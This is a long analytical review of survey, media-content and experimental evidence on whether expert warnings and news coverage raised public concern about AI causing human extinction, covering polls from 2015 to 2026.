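The most direct evidence is a two-wave survey from 2020, reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022). The research organisation NORC questioned 1,936 Americans in March and 1,205 of them again in the autumn. In the first wave, respondents wrote down the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half (48%) gave something general, such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% mentioned a danger, 11% science fiction, 9% a specific product or use and 9% a benefit.

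Thirty-five people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, 15 named *I, Robot* and ten named *2001* or HAL. A few thought of friendlier machines, such as those in *Star Trek*. Only 56 people, about 3%, wrote about AI taking over or ending the world. Adding everyone who thought of *The Terminator* would bring that to at most 5%. So extinction did not readily come to mind for most people in 2020, though polls before and after that year found about half the public worried when asked about it.

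Brewer and colleagues found that people who watched more science fiction were no more fearful of AI than others, which is evidence against the idea that films had been teaching people to fear it. Heavier viewers were more likely to think of a film, but no more likely to mention a danger. Their viewing also did not predict whether they became more or less supportive of AI over the following six months.

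This is weaker evidence against the influence of films than it appears. A person can know what the Terminator is without watching science fiction every week. If nearly everyone has picked up the idea of killer robots, comparing fans with other people will reveal little about its effect, because both groups have been exposed to it. The survey also measured support for AI, not fear of extinction.

How often viewers talked about technology or followed news about it may have mattered more. Science fiction fans who regularly discussed technology with family, friends or colleagues became less supportive of AI. Their predicted later support was 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.65 for fans who never discussed it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that menacing machines are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. Among people who regularly followed technology news, by contrast, fans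 ended up more favourable to AI than non-viewers. The combined effects of viewing and these habits were small, together explaining less than one percentage point of the variation in later support.

News coverage is a less convincing source of the public's earlier fear, at least in 2020. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 stories about AI from leading American newspapers and broadcasters, and found that 55% presented AI as a means of progress while 33% presented it as a danger that might get out of control. The public's own first thoughts about AI leaned slightly towards danger. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both benefits and dangers, but on balance they became more supportive of AI over the six months. The public's unease therefore persisted even though regularly following such news would have reduced it.

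### Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the 2015 baseline

Monmouth's first poll is hard to treat as a measure of concern before elites spoke, because some very famous people had already warned about AI. In October 2014 Elon Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Monmouth began its interviews less than four months later and asked a question in similar words, so some of the 44% may have been repeating a headline about Hawking.

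Elite alarm goes back even further. *Scary Robots*, a study of public responses to AI, quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who complained that excitable predictions by some AI professionals had "sometimes terrified" journalists. No American poll can show what people would have thought if scientists had never speculated about intelligent machines.

In 2015, however, only 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 45% of people with some college education and 54% of those with a high school education or less. Under Zaller's RAS model, we would expect a different pattern if Hawking and Musk were the main cause. Graduates tend to follow public affairs more closely, so they should have been the first to take up the warnings. Concern also hardly varied with how much people had heard about recent AI developments.

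Education is only a rough proxy for attention to the warnings, and a group's level of concern doesn't show how much its concern changed. For example, the warnings could have raised concern among graduates from 20% to 28% and still left them the least concerned group. But the warnings would not explain why people with the least schooling were the most concerned.

In 2015, 30% of Monmouth's respondents had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". Interviewers gave everyone a one-sentence explanation, and almost everyone then said how worried they were. Answers from people who had just learned what AI was may well be non-attitudes, meaning opinions made up on the spot. They could also reflect a real unease about thinking machines among people who didn't know the technical name. Either way, Hawking's warning can't have influenced these answers much, unless people remembered it but forgot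 that it was about AI.

The public's views also differed from those of ordinary AI researchers. Zhang and Dafoe compared their respondents with experts surveyed in 2016, who on average gave high-level machine intelligence a 27% chance of being extremely good for humanity and a 9% chance of being extremely bad. Among the public, 5% expected an extremely good outcome and 12% an extremely bad one. An average probability isn't directly comparable to a share of people, but the experts leaned towards hope and the public towards fear. People who took their cues from the typical researcher would have been more optimistic, but hardly anyone hears from typical researchers, and far more people had heard of Hawking.

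Zhang and Dafoe also had some respondents read a short news article about an AI arms race with China that quoted either Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war or Hawking on using AI for the good of all. The Musk article slightly reduced support for military investment in AI, and the Hawking article had no detectable effect on policy views. The researchers did not test whether either article made people more afraid.

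### How much of the 2023 concern was old?

Monmouth found 44% of respondents worried in 2015 and 55% in January 2023, so the earlier level was four-fifths of the later one. If concern stayed at its 2015 level in between, only the 11-point rise needs a recent cause. Monmouth interviewed different people each time, so the polls cannot show how many of those worried in 2023 had already been worried in 2015.

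The 44% in Monmouth's 2015 poll is probably close only by coincidence to the 46% who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so the two figures don't show that concern stayed the same over those eight years. Monmouth asked a milder question and did not offer "unsure" as an answer. If YouGov had asked its own question in 2015, it might well have found fewer than 44% concerned.

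The 11-point rise could have happened at any time between April 2015 and January 2023. The British figures on contingency plans and the HarrisX poll suggest that some of it came before ChatGPT, but neither measured quite the same thing.

Earlier concern explains less of the 2023 results on questions that went beyond general worry. Many people had long told pollsters that intelligent machines might threaten humanity, but far fewer had ranked AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. In Britain, the share choosing AI as a likely cause rose from 7% in early 2022 to 17% in mid-2023.

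## Did concern rise when experts and the news gave warning?

YouGov asked the same question about extinction repeatedly, and the concern it recorded drifted down for more than a year and a half. If the warnings of spring 2023 had made people more afraid of extinction, its figures should have risen. But YouGov started asking a few days too late to measure the effect of the pause letter.

### YouGov's question over two years

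YouGov first asked Americans its extinction question on 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter made headlines. Because there is no earlier reading with the same wording, the series could not show whether the letter had raised concern that week, even from, say, 35% to 46%. The CAIS statement came eight weeks later, and the series has at least one reading before it and one after.

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
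|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The late-2024 figure comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and both 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025). YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its samples of about 1,100, so the margin on the difference between two samples is about 5.7 points. The ten-point fall from April 2023 to late 2024 is well outside that margin, and the six-point rise in spring 2025 is just outside it. The three-point fall by November 2023 could easily be due to chance.

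Some polls sampled all adults and others only citizens, and the surrounding questions also varied. Neither difference is likely to account for a ten-point change, since concern stayed at 46% when YouGov rearranged its questionnaire in April 2023.

The share of people who said they were *not* concerned changed more at first than the share who were concerned. It rose from 40% in April 2023 to 47% when YouGov (2023) asked again in November, which put the unconcerned ahead of the concerned. Those "not at all concerned" rose from 17% to 23%. In March 2024 YouGov found 44% unconcerned, with about 17% giving neither kind of answer. Among people with an opinion, concern fell from 53% in April 2023 to 48% in November and 47% the following March. Nearly all of that decline came between the April and November polls, a period that included the CAIS statement.

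That counts against the idea that Americans learned to fear extinction from the statement, but it doesn't rule out a brief scare. Concern could have jumped in June and fallen back by November, and two readings seven months apart would have missed it. Tappin and Hewitt found that half the effect of a party cue had gone after three days, which makes a short-lived jump quite plausible.

### April and June 2023

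Rethink Priorities polled much closer to the event, asking Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, first on 14 April and then on 2–3 June, three days after the statement appeared. Hinton left Google and Altman testified between the two polls, so the comparison covers most of that spring's best-known warnings, but not the pause letter. Both times, Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, asked the same question and adjusted the answers with the same kind of statistical model.

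| Worry in daily life | April 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little | 44% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| More than that | 8% | 8% |

Rethink Priorities published the first and third rows and the total for the first two, from which the others follow by subtraction. It summed up the change with a measure called the probability of superiority. Pick one person at random from each poll and ask how often the June person is the more worried, counting ties as half:

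P(June more worried) + ½ × P(equally worried).

Using the table's figures, the June person is more worried in 36.3% of pairs and equally worried in 31.5%. Counting ties as half gives 36.3 + 15.8, or about 52%. No change would give 50%. If ten people in every hundred had moved from "not at all" to "a fair amount", the result would have been 57%. The actual movement was about three in every hundred, and Rethink Priorities could not rule out no change or even a very small fall.

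Worry in daily life is a demanding test of concern, because a person could agree fully with the CAIS statement and still not worry about AI day to day. The question also covered all of AI's harms, so a new fear of extinction might not have been visible among older worries about jobs and privacy. And some respondents presumably hadn't yet heard of the statement, which was three days old. Even so, a month of warnings from famous people changed the public's everyday worry very little.

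Britain is the only place where a measure of concern jumped at about the time of the statement. The share of Britons who chose AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 7% in early 2022 to 17% just after the statement, and AI was the only cause on the list to gain. Yet YouGov (2023) found Britons no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their own lifetime. ChatGPT's entire rise also fell within the 15 months between the two polls, so the statement can't account for the whole increase.

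### Who thinks of AI without being asked

Answers also changed in surveys that ask people to name the danger themselves. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans on Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware if they name AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they name "technology".

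| Date | Named AI as a possible cause of extinction |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| 2025 | 24% |

Otto, who published the series for the Observatory, calls the method rough. Each wave has about 300 respondents, some of whom contradict themselves or clearly don't take the questions seriously. Otto doesn't think the 24% means much by itself but is confident about the upward trend. The Observatory also has a stake in the answer. Otto writes that "we're not there yet" about majority support for regulation to prevent extinction.

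With samples this small, a change between consecutive waves has to be about five or six points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from December 2022 to April 2023 was just large enough, and the rise from 2024 to 2025 was well above the threshold. The rise from April 2023 to April 2024, the year of the CAIS statement, was only three points and could be due to chance. The series is therefore better evidence of a long rise in awareness than of any particular warning having caused it.

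In its write-up of the April 2023 wave, the Existential Risk Observatory tentatively attributed the first rise, from 6.9% to 12.3%, to the surge of coverage about ChatGPT, which at least 80% of respondents in each of its surveys had heard of. But the pause letter was already public by then, so we can't tell from the timing whether the rise came from the ChatGPT coverage or the letter's warning. The write-up also reported the growth as "178 percent", but it was 78%.

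Awareness more than tripled between the end of 2022 and 2025, while concern on YouGov's question fell and then recovered. These results are compatible because the questions measure different things. YouGov's question mentions both AI and extinction, so someone with a vague unease about thinking machines can answer "somewhat concerned" without ever having connected the two. The Observatory's respondents have to make that connection themselves. Suppose 45 in every 100 people feel that unease throughout. If seven of them think of AI when someone mentions extinction in 2022, and 24 do in 2025 after years of headlines, awareness more than triples without anyone becoming more uneasy.

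People can also name a danger without fearing it. Someone who reads an article mocking the idea of an AI apocalypse learns that people talk about one, and may later list AI as a danger, third after nuclear war and climate change, while thinking such an apocalypse absurdly unlikely. News coverage can therefore raise awareness and lower concern at once, as agenda-setting research would lead one to expect.

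### A large rise in general unease

Broader concern about AI did rise a lot in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows the trend in whether Americans say the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
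| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

The figure was still 52% in June 2026. Pew's polls are better evidence of change than any opt-in panel, because Pew used probability samples and asked the same question each time. Its 2023 poll had 11,201 respondents, so a 14-point rise is too large to be sampling error.

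The poll dates are less helpful, because several events fell between them. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the polls before and after the jump ran from 12 to 18 December 2022 and from 31 July to 6 August 2023. ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks at the time of the first poll. By the second, GPT-4 had been released, the pause letter and the CAIS statement had been published, Hinton had resigned, and there had been months of news stories about students cheating. Any of these could have contributed to the jump.

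Respondents also had to compare two feelings, so the "more concerned" share can rise because people lose enthusiasm. Most of the increase came from people who would earlier have called their feelings evenly mixed. The share also combines people who dislike automated customer service with people who fear human extinction. In the same poll, 53% told Pew that AI does more to hurt than to help keep personal information private, which is a good reason to be concerned about AI in daily life but has nothing to do with extinction.

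Still, general concern had not fallen three years later, whereas a passing scare should have worn off by 2024, as the effects of single messages do in experiments. Concern about extinction, as measured by YouGov's question, fell in 2024, while Pew's figure for general concern held steady. Whatever made Americans warier of AI in 2023 seems to have had a lasting effect on their general attitude and a weaker or earlier effect on their fear of extinction.

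### What the news carried

People got a good deal of alarming news about AI. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles about AI published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including CNN, Fox News, the BBC and the *Daily Mail*. The monthly average rose more than sixfold, from 132 articles to 842, though the paper's abstract calls the increase tenfold.

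They then had a program label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as someone warning someone else or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying that share by the number of articles, which also rose sharply, gives about 50 articles a month with some mention of danger before the release and about 377 after it. Sentences about warnings tripled as a share of the total. Company heads, politicians and people making statements also became more prominent, so readers were getting more elite cues as well as more news.

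Much of the danger described in the news was not extinction. Two people separately read 400 of the danger-related sentences and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier ones and about two-thirds of the later ones. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to specific abuses such as fraud. The share of sentences describing broad, unspecified threats from AI also grew, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Readers could fairly conclude from the coverage that AI was dangerous in a general way.

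The study compares two six-month blocks, so it cannot show how much of the change came with the chatbot in December and how much with the pause letter in March. It stops on 31 May 2023, a day after the CAIS statement. It also leaves out paywalled papers such as the *New York Times*, and five of its 18 sites are Indian.

Other studies of tone found less dramatic results. For the master's thesis *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) scored the emotional language of 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, while talk about the future became more positive. Paluch found no reliable overall change in tone or in talk about the future between the month before ChatGPT's release and the month after. But that comparison ends before the spring warnings, and Paluch's search for the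 exact phrase "artificial intelligence" missed stories that mention only ChatGPT. In Britain, Roe and Perkins read 671 headlines from January to May 2023 for *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* and found that they alternated between promise and danger.

Only a small part of the coverage was about extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles by whether their main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or neither. Most had no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks multiplied, while those about long-term risks rose only modestly. A blog post from the University of Nottingham (2023) reports a database search that found just over 2,000 English-language articles on AI and existential risk since 2005, with interest picking up from around 2017. The 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied published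 about 5,000 articles on AI in half a year. The two searches worked differently, but the contrast suggests that there were many more stories about topics such as homework, chatbots and share prices than about human extinction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" also stayed extremely low through both the pause letter and the CAIS statement, even though searches for AI in general had risen sharply after ChatGPT's release. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, so the result suits their argument. Low search numbers also don't prove a lack of interest, since people who have just read a news story about extinction may feel no need to look it up. But if the public had become newly afraid of extinction, more people would probably have searched for it.

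### A Dutch panel matched to its newspapers

National averages can't show whether the people who read the alarming articles were the ones who became alarmed. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested this in the Netherlands by interviewing the same people repeatedly during 2023 and matching their answers to what their usual newspapers and news sites had published about ChatGPT. They wanted to know whether the press was creating a "moral panic", a burst of public fear out of proportion to the threat.

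The analysis began with 1,212 adults in January and February. Three more waves followed in March and April, July and August, and September and October, when 750 people remained. The researchers also gathered 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT from 11 Dutch news organisations. Software translated each sentence about ChatGPT into English and classed it as positive, neutral or negative. Its classifications agreed fairly well with a human reader's on a test of 100 sentences. An article's tone was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones.

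Each person's exposure to good or bad news was then the sum, over all outlets, of

days read per week × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone,

using the articles from the four weeks before each interview. For example, a woman who read one paper five days a week, when it had run 20 articles with an average tone of −0.2, would score 5 × 20 × (−0.2) = −20. If bad news made people gloomy about ChatGPT, people with lower scores should have become gloomier by the next interview.

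News did help people learn that ChatGPT existed. The share who had heard of it rose from 56% to 88% over the four waves. Among people who hadn't heard of it by one interview, a predicted 54% of those with high news exposure would learn of it by the next, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. These estimates adjust for education, age, social media use and enthusiasm for technology.

The tone of the news had no detectable effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse. The estimated effect of negative coverage was −0.01 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04. This is compatible with a small effect, but not with one much bigger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Stronger language in the coverage didn't affect how large an impact people expected, either. Once the researchers had allowed for people's earlier answers, views of ChatGPT's effect on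 society became slightly more positive over the year.

The overall trend hides a spring dip in the raw averages. On a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), the average was 3.58 in the first wave, 3.32 in March and April, and 3.54 by the summer. The dip is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size, and it came around the time of GPT-4 and the pause letter. It may have been a short-lived scare that YouGov's series would have missed. But only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the question, and many had heard of it only since the winter. If these latecomers were more suspicious of technology, the average would have dropped without anybody changing their mind.

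The study has obvious limits as evidence on whether warnings raised Americans' concern about extinction. The researchers asked about ChatGPT's effect on society, never about extinction, and they knew what people usually read but not which articles they had actually seen. The tone of Dutch coverage was also fairly stable, and negative sentences became less common over the year, so readers saw little growing alarm. Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that without a panic in the press, they couldn't properly test whether the press spreads panic to the public. Comparing the readers of different papers will also miss most of the effect of a warning so famous that every outlet carries it.

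The study is still evidence against the simplest version of cue-taking, in which people adopt the tone of their newspaper's coverage. Dutch readers became aware of the issue through the news but seem to have got their opinions about it from somewhere else.

### Were people who followed the news more worried?

Under Zaller's RAS model, people who follow the news should respond most to warnings from experts who carry no party label. But in a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried for the human race as people who had heard little or nothing. The share who had heard a lot had risen from 12% in 2015 to 35%.

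Attention grew most among people under 35, from 12% to 45%, but their worry rose only four points over those eight years, compared with 12 points among people aged 55 and over. The difference is weak evidence because each group had only a couple of hundred people, but if following AI news made people afraid, we would expect worry to have risen most among the under-35s.

However, Monmouth conducted its poll two months before the pause letter. The poll shows that the news from 2015 to early 2023 hadn't made people who paid attention to it more fearful than others, but it doesn't measure the effect of the later warnings.

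Nanji reports that by late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. This gap is weak evidence that two years of warnings had raised concern among those who listened, because the group is small. In March 2024 only 10% of YouGov's respondents claimed to know a great deal about AI. If the share was similar in the later sample, the group had about 110 people, and its figure could be off by nine points or more by chance alone.

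Age explains some of the gap too. Among under-30s, 20% claimed to know a great deal, compared with 7% of older people, and younger people on YouGov's panel were far more likely to express concern about extinction. If the age pattern of April 2023 still held, age would account for about four of the 13 points. Careless respondents could account for more, since someone who always clicks the strongest answer is counted as both very knowledgeable and very concerned.

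Self-selection may also affect the results. People who become frightened of AI may start reading about it, which raises the average level of worry among knowledgeable respondents. Enthusiasts who read about AI for pleasure lower it. The two effects might have cancelled out in January 2023, and there might have been more worriers among the readers by late 2024. Neither poll can show whether the reading came before the worry.

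Pew's figures are more useful because they cover the same groups before and after. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports how concern changed among people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard a little. The figures for people who had heard nothing can be calculated from the national total. For example, the December 2022 figure is *x* in the equation 0.26 × 31 + 0.59 × 39 + 0.15 × *x* = 38.

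| Heard about AI | Share of adults, December 2022 | Share of adults, August 2023 | More concerned than excited, December 2022 | More concerned than excited, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 26% | 33% | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 59% | 56% | 39% | 58% |
| Nothing | 15% | 10% | about 46% | about 40% |

The apparent fall in the last row is weak evidence of a real decline, because rounding alone could shift the figure by several points and many people must have left that group between the polls after hearing something. But the group shows no sign of the 16-to-19-point rise among everyone else. The RAS model would predict that pattern for an intense campaign, in which even people who pay little attention hear the message and only those who hear nothing keep their views.

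Self-selection is a smaller problem here because it can move worried people from one row of the table to another but cannot raise the national total, which went up by 14 points. Something people heard or saw between December and August must have raised it. Pew's question about how much people had heard can't be used to identify the cause, because a person could have "heard a lot" about AI from a report of Hinton's resignation or from a relative demonstrating ChatGPT.

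## Do people change their minds when shown a warning?

In a poll of 7–11 April 2023, while the pause letter was still news, YouGov randomly assigned each of 1,000 respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Random assignment avoids the self-selection that complicates the surveys. One version didn't mention the letter. Another first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The third also told them that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

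| Wording | Support a pause | Oppose | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| With the letter | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| With the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Each group had about 333 people. The margin of error on the difference between the first two is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333) ≈ 7.5 points.

The letter added 4 points, well inside that margin, and the critics took away 1. YouGov would have needed about 1,160 people in each group to tell a 4-point difference from chance.

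YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, which is a fair description of the three percentages, but the letter's true effect could have been anything from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 11.5. In Guisinger and Saunders' experiments, experts without a party label persuaded about one in five of the people who didn't already agree with them. The same rate here would have added 8 or 9 points, which is within that range, so the experiment can't rule out quite a strong elite cue. Some people who got the plain question had presumably already heard of the letter, which had been in the news for more than a week.

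On 3 April, 69% had supported a pause when asked a version of the question that mentioned the letter but not its critics. The fall to 61% is larger than its margin of error of about 5 points. YouGov had moved the question to a different place in the survey, several days had passed, and the later sample included only citizens. Some combination of these changes had a larger visible effect than mentioning the thousand technology leaders.

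The sentence about the letter also did several things at once. It told people that AI carried profound risks, it told them who thought so, and it put the dangers of AI in their minds just before they answered. Only the part about who thought so is an elite cue. To measure its effect, an experimenter has to keep the warning the same and change the name attached to it:

effect of the source = opinion after the named warning − opinion after the same warning with no name.

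Researchers could measure the effect of a warning's content by changing the words while keeping the name attached to it. They could also measure the effect of mentioning AI at all by comparing people who read something neutral about it with people who read nothing.

### Headlines, articles and arguments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on extinction warnings. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online studies with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, harms it already causes, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style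 would not affect the results.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one person in four moved up one point and nobody else moved. When the third study used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be expected to look significant even if no headline had any effect.

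The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They found no consistent sign that it does, and people rated the immediate harms as likelier than extinction regardless of what they had read. In the first study, the extinction headlines even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The increase in the third study was 0.12 points, which could have been chance. If this effect is real, people largely took from the headlines a general sense that AI is powerful and dangerous. The control group read nothing about AI, so the results also don't separate the effect of the headlines' content from the effect of mentioning AI at all.

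An American experiment from May 2024 dealt with that difficulty by giving even the control group a one-sentence definition of AI. Other participants also read a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits or its risks. Those who read about the risks rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale than the control group did. Those who read about the benefits rated them 0.40 points higher. Merely mentioning AI can't explain differences in opposite directions, so the articles' content must have mattered.

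But the 0.80 may be too large. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. The control group, which had no article to skip, ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the other two. If this removed impatient people only from the groups with articles, the groups were no longer alike. The articles also dealt mostly with everyday matters such as schooling and surveillance.

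*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, describes an Oxford master's student's experiment in which 1,200 Americans were randomly assigned to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that very powerful AI might cause a disaster through misuse or loss of control. One emphasized the danger, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

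The frightening article also increased support for a pause the most, even though readers found it less credible than the others. All three groups of readers supported regulation more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the articles were not significant. People who already think regulation would work may not need to be frightened as much to support it. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the differences.

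Arguments alone had much less effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey in which people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. About 65% kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. With 500 people, that is roughly 100 increases and 75 decreases, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The genuine arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, and the starting average across the survey was 24%.

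One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI could contribute a lot to music production. It came third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, ahead of two real arguments for the danger of AI, yet respondents rated it the third most compelling. How compelling people found an argument was evidently a poor guide to whether it changed their answers.

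An early round with 40 people listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, a split unlikely to occur by chance. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Newspapers in 2023 often printed a warning and a dismissal in the same story, as Reuters did with Klein and Thrun, so an experiment in which people read only the warning may not closely resemble reading the news. YouGov's wording that mentioned critics showed no such reversal, but too few people saw it for the result to be conclusive.

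### The same people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory tested real news items and videos. For its first study, Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Everyone answered questions, read or watched one item about AI and extinction, and answered the questions again. The Observatory reports that the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven new items, the average rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. The Observatory also reports that concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

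These are large changes for a few minutes of reading or watching, but neither study had a control group. Someone who gives an estimate, watches a video about extinction and is then asked the same question again can easily guess which way the researchers expect the answer to move. Some people also change their answers for no apparent reason, as some did in the AI Impacts survey.

The Observatory's other main measure, based on its question about three possible causes of extinction, is weaker still. It counted awareness as having increased if AI moved up a person's list or appeared on it for the first time, which happened for 40% of people on average in the first study. But people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI fresh in mind, and under Zaller's RAS model, that could change their answers even if they were no more convinced. The measure also counts only increases.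 By the same rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments worked on 20% of people and ignored the 15% who moved the other way.

In a pilot study, Noah Wilson asked readers whether a three-minute article on superintelligence had changed how concerned they were about catastrophic risks, and 52% said it had left them moderately or much more concerned. Some may have said this because they thought the researcher wanted to hear it. The study didn't measure their concern before they read the article, so we can't check whether it actually rose.

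A public talk at Harvard in March 2026 gave people much longer to think. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They were asked to assume that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards.

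| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We can infer almost nothing about the public from the starting levels. Before the talk, 93% of these people agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Most people who spend an evening on a book with that title are already interested or worried. Their average change can't be applied to other people either. Someone who would never attend might dismiss the whole argument, or might be more impressed than anyone in the room because it was new to them. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced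 were more likely to leave early, the average change is too high.

Even in an audience like this, it is possible to see whose views changed. Newcomers changed most, as expected if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. Estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them, whereas nobody answered the counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey.

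Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much attendees had already heard about the subject and their estimates before the talk. If hearing the arguments permanently raised people's estimates by about ten points, those who had heard a great deal should have started higher. Perhaps the effect of hearing them earlier had faded, or perhaps the newcomers came because they were already unusually frightened. After the talk, the newcomers gave higher estimates than the people who knew the subject well, which could reflect a lasting change of mind or the mood of the evening.

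### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Most of these tests can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the words, because both changed together. The Observatory noticed that items from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time* tended to do better than two from Fox News, and suggested that trusted outlets persuade more. More than 80% of participants trusted each of the first four outlets to some degree, compared with about 58% for Fox. But the content differed too. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns over AI, while one of the *Time* articles, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for AI to be shut down. Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by 11 points, while another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. The outlet's reputation can't explain that difference, though chance might, since only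 50 people saw each item.

There was a similar disagreement about Stephen Hawking. One reader of the Observatory's first study thought a CNN video had worked well because of Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another, commenting on Otto's summary, replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had no remarkable effect, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Barrat might simply be a good speaker. To test whether Hawking's reputation mattered, an experimenter would have to present the same words as coming from each man.

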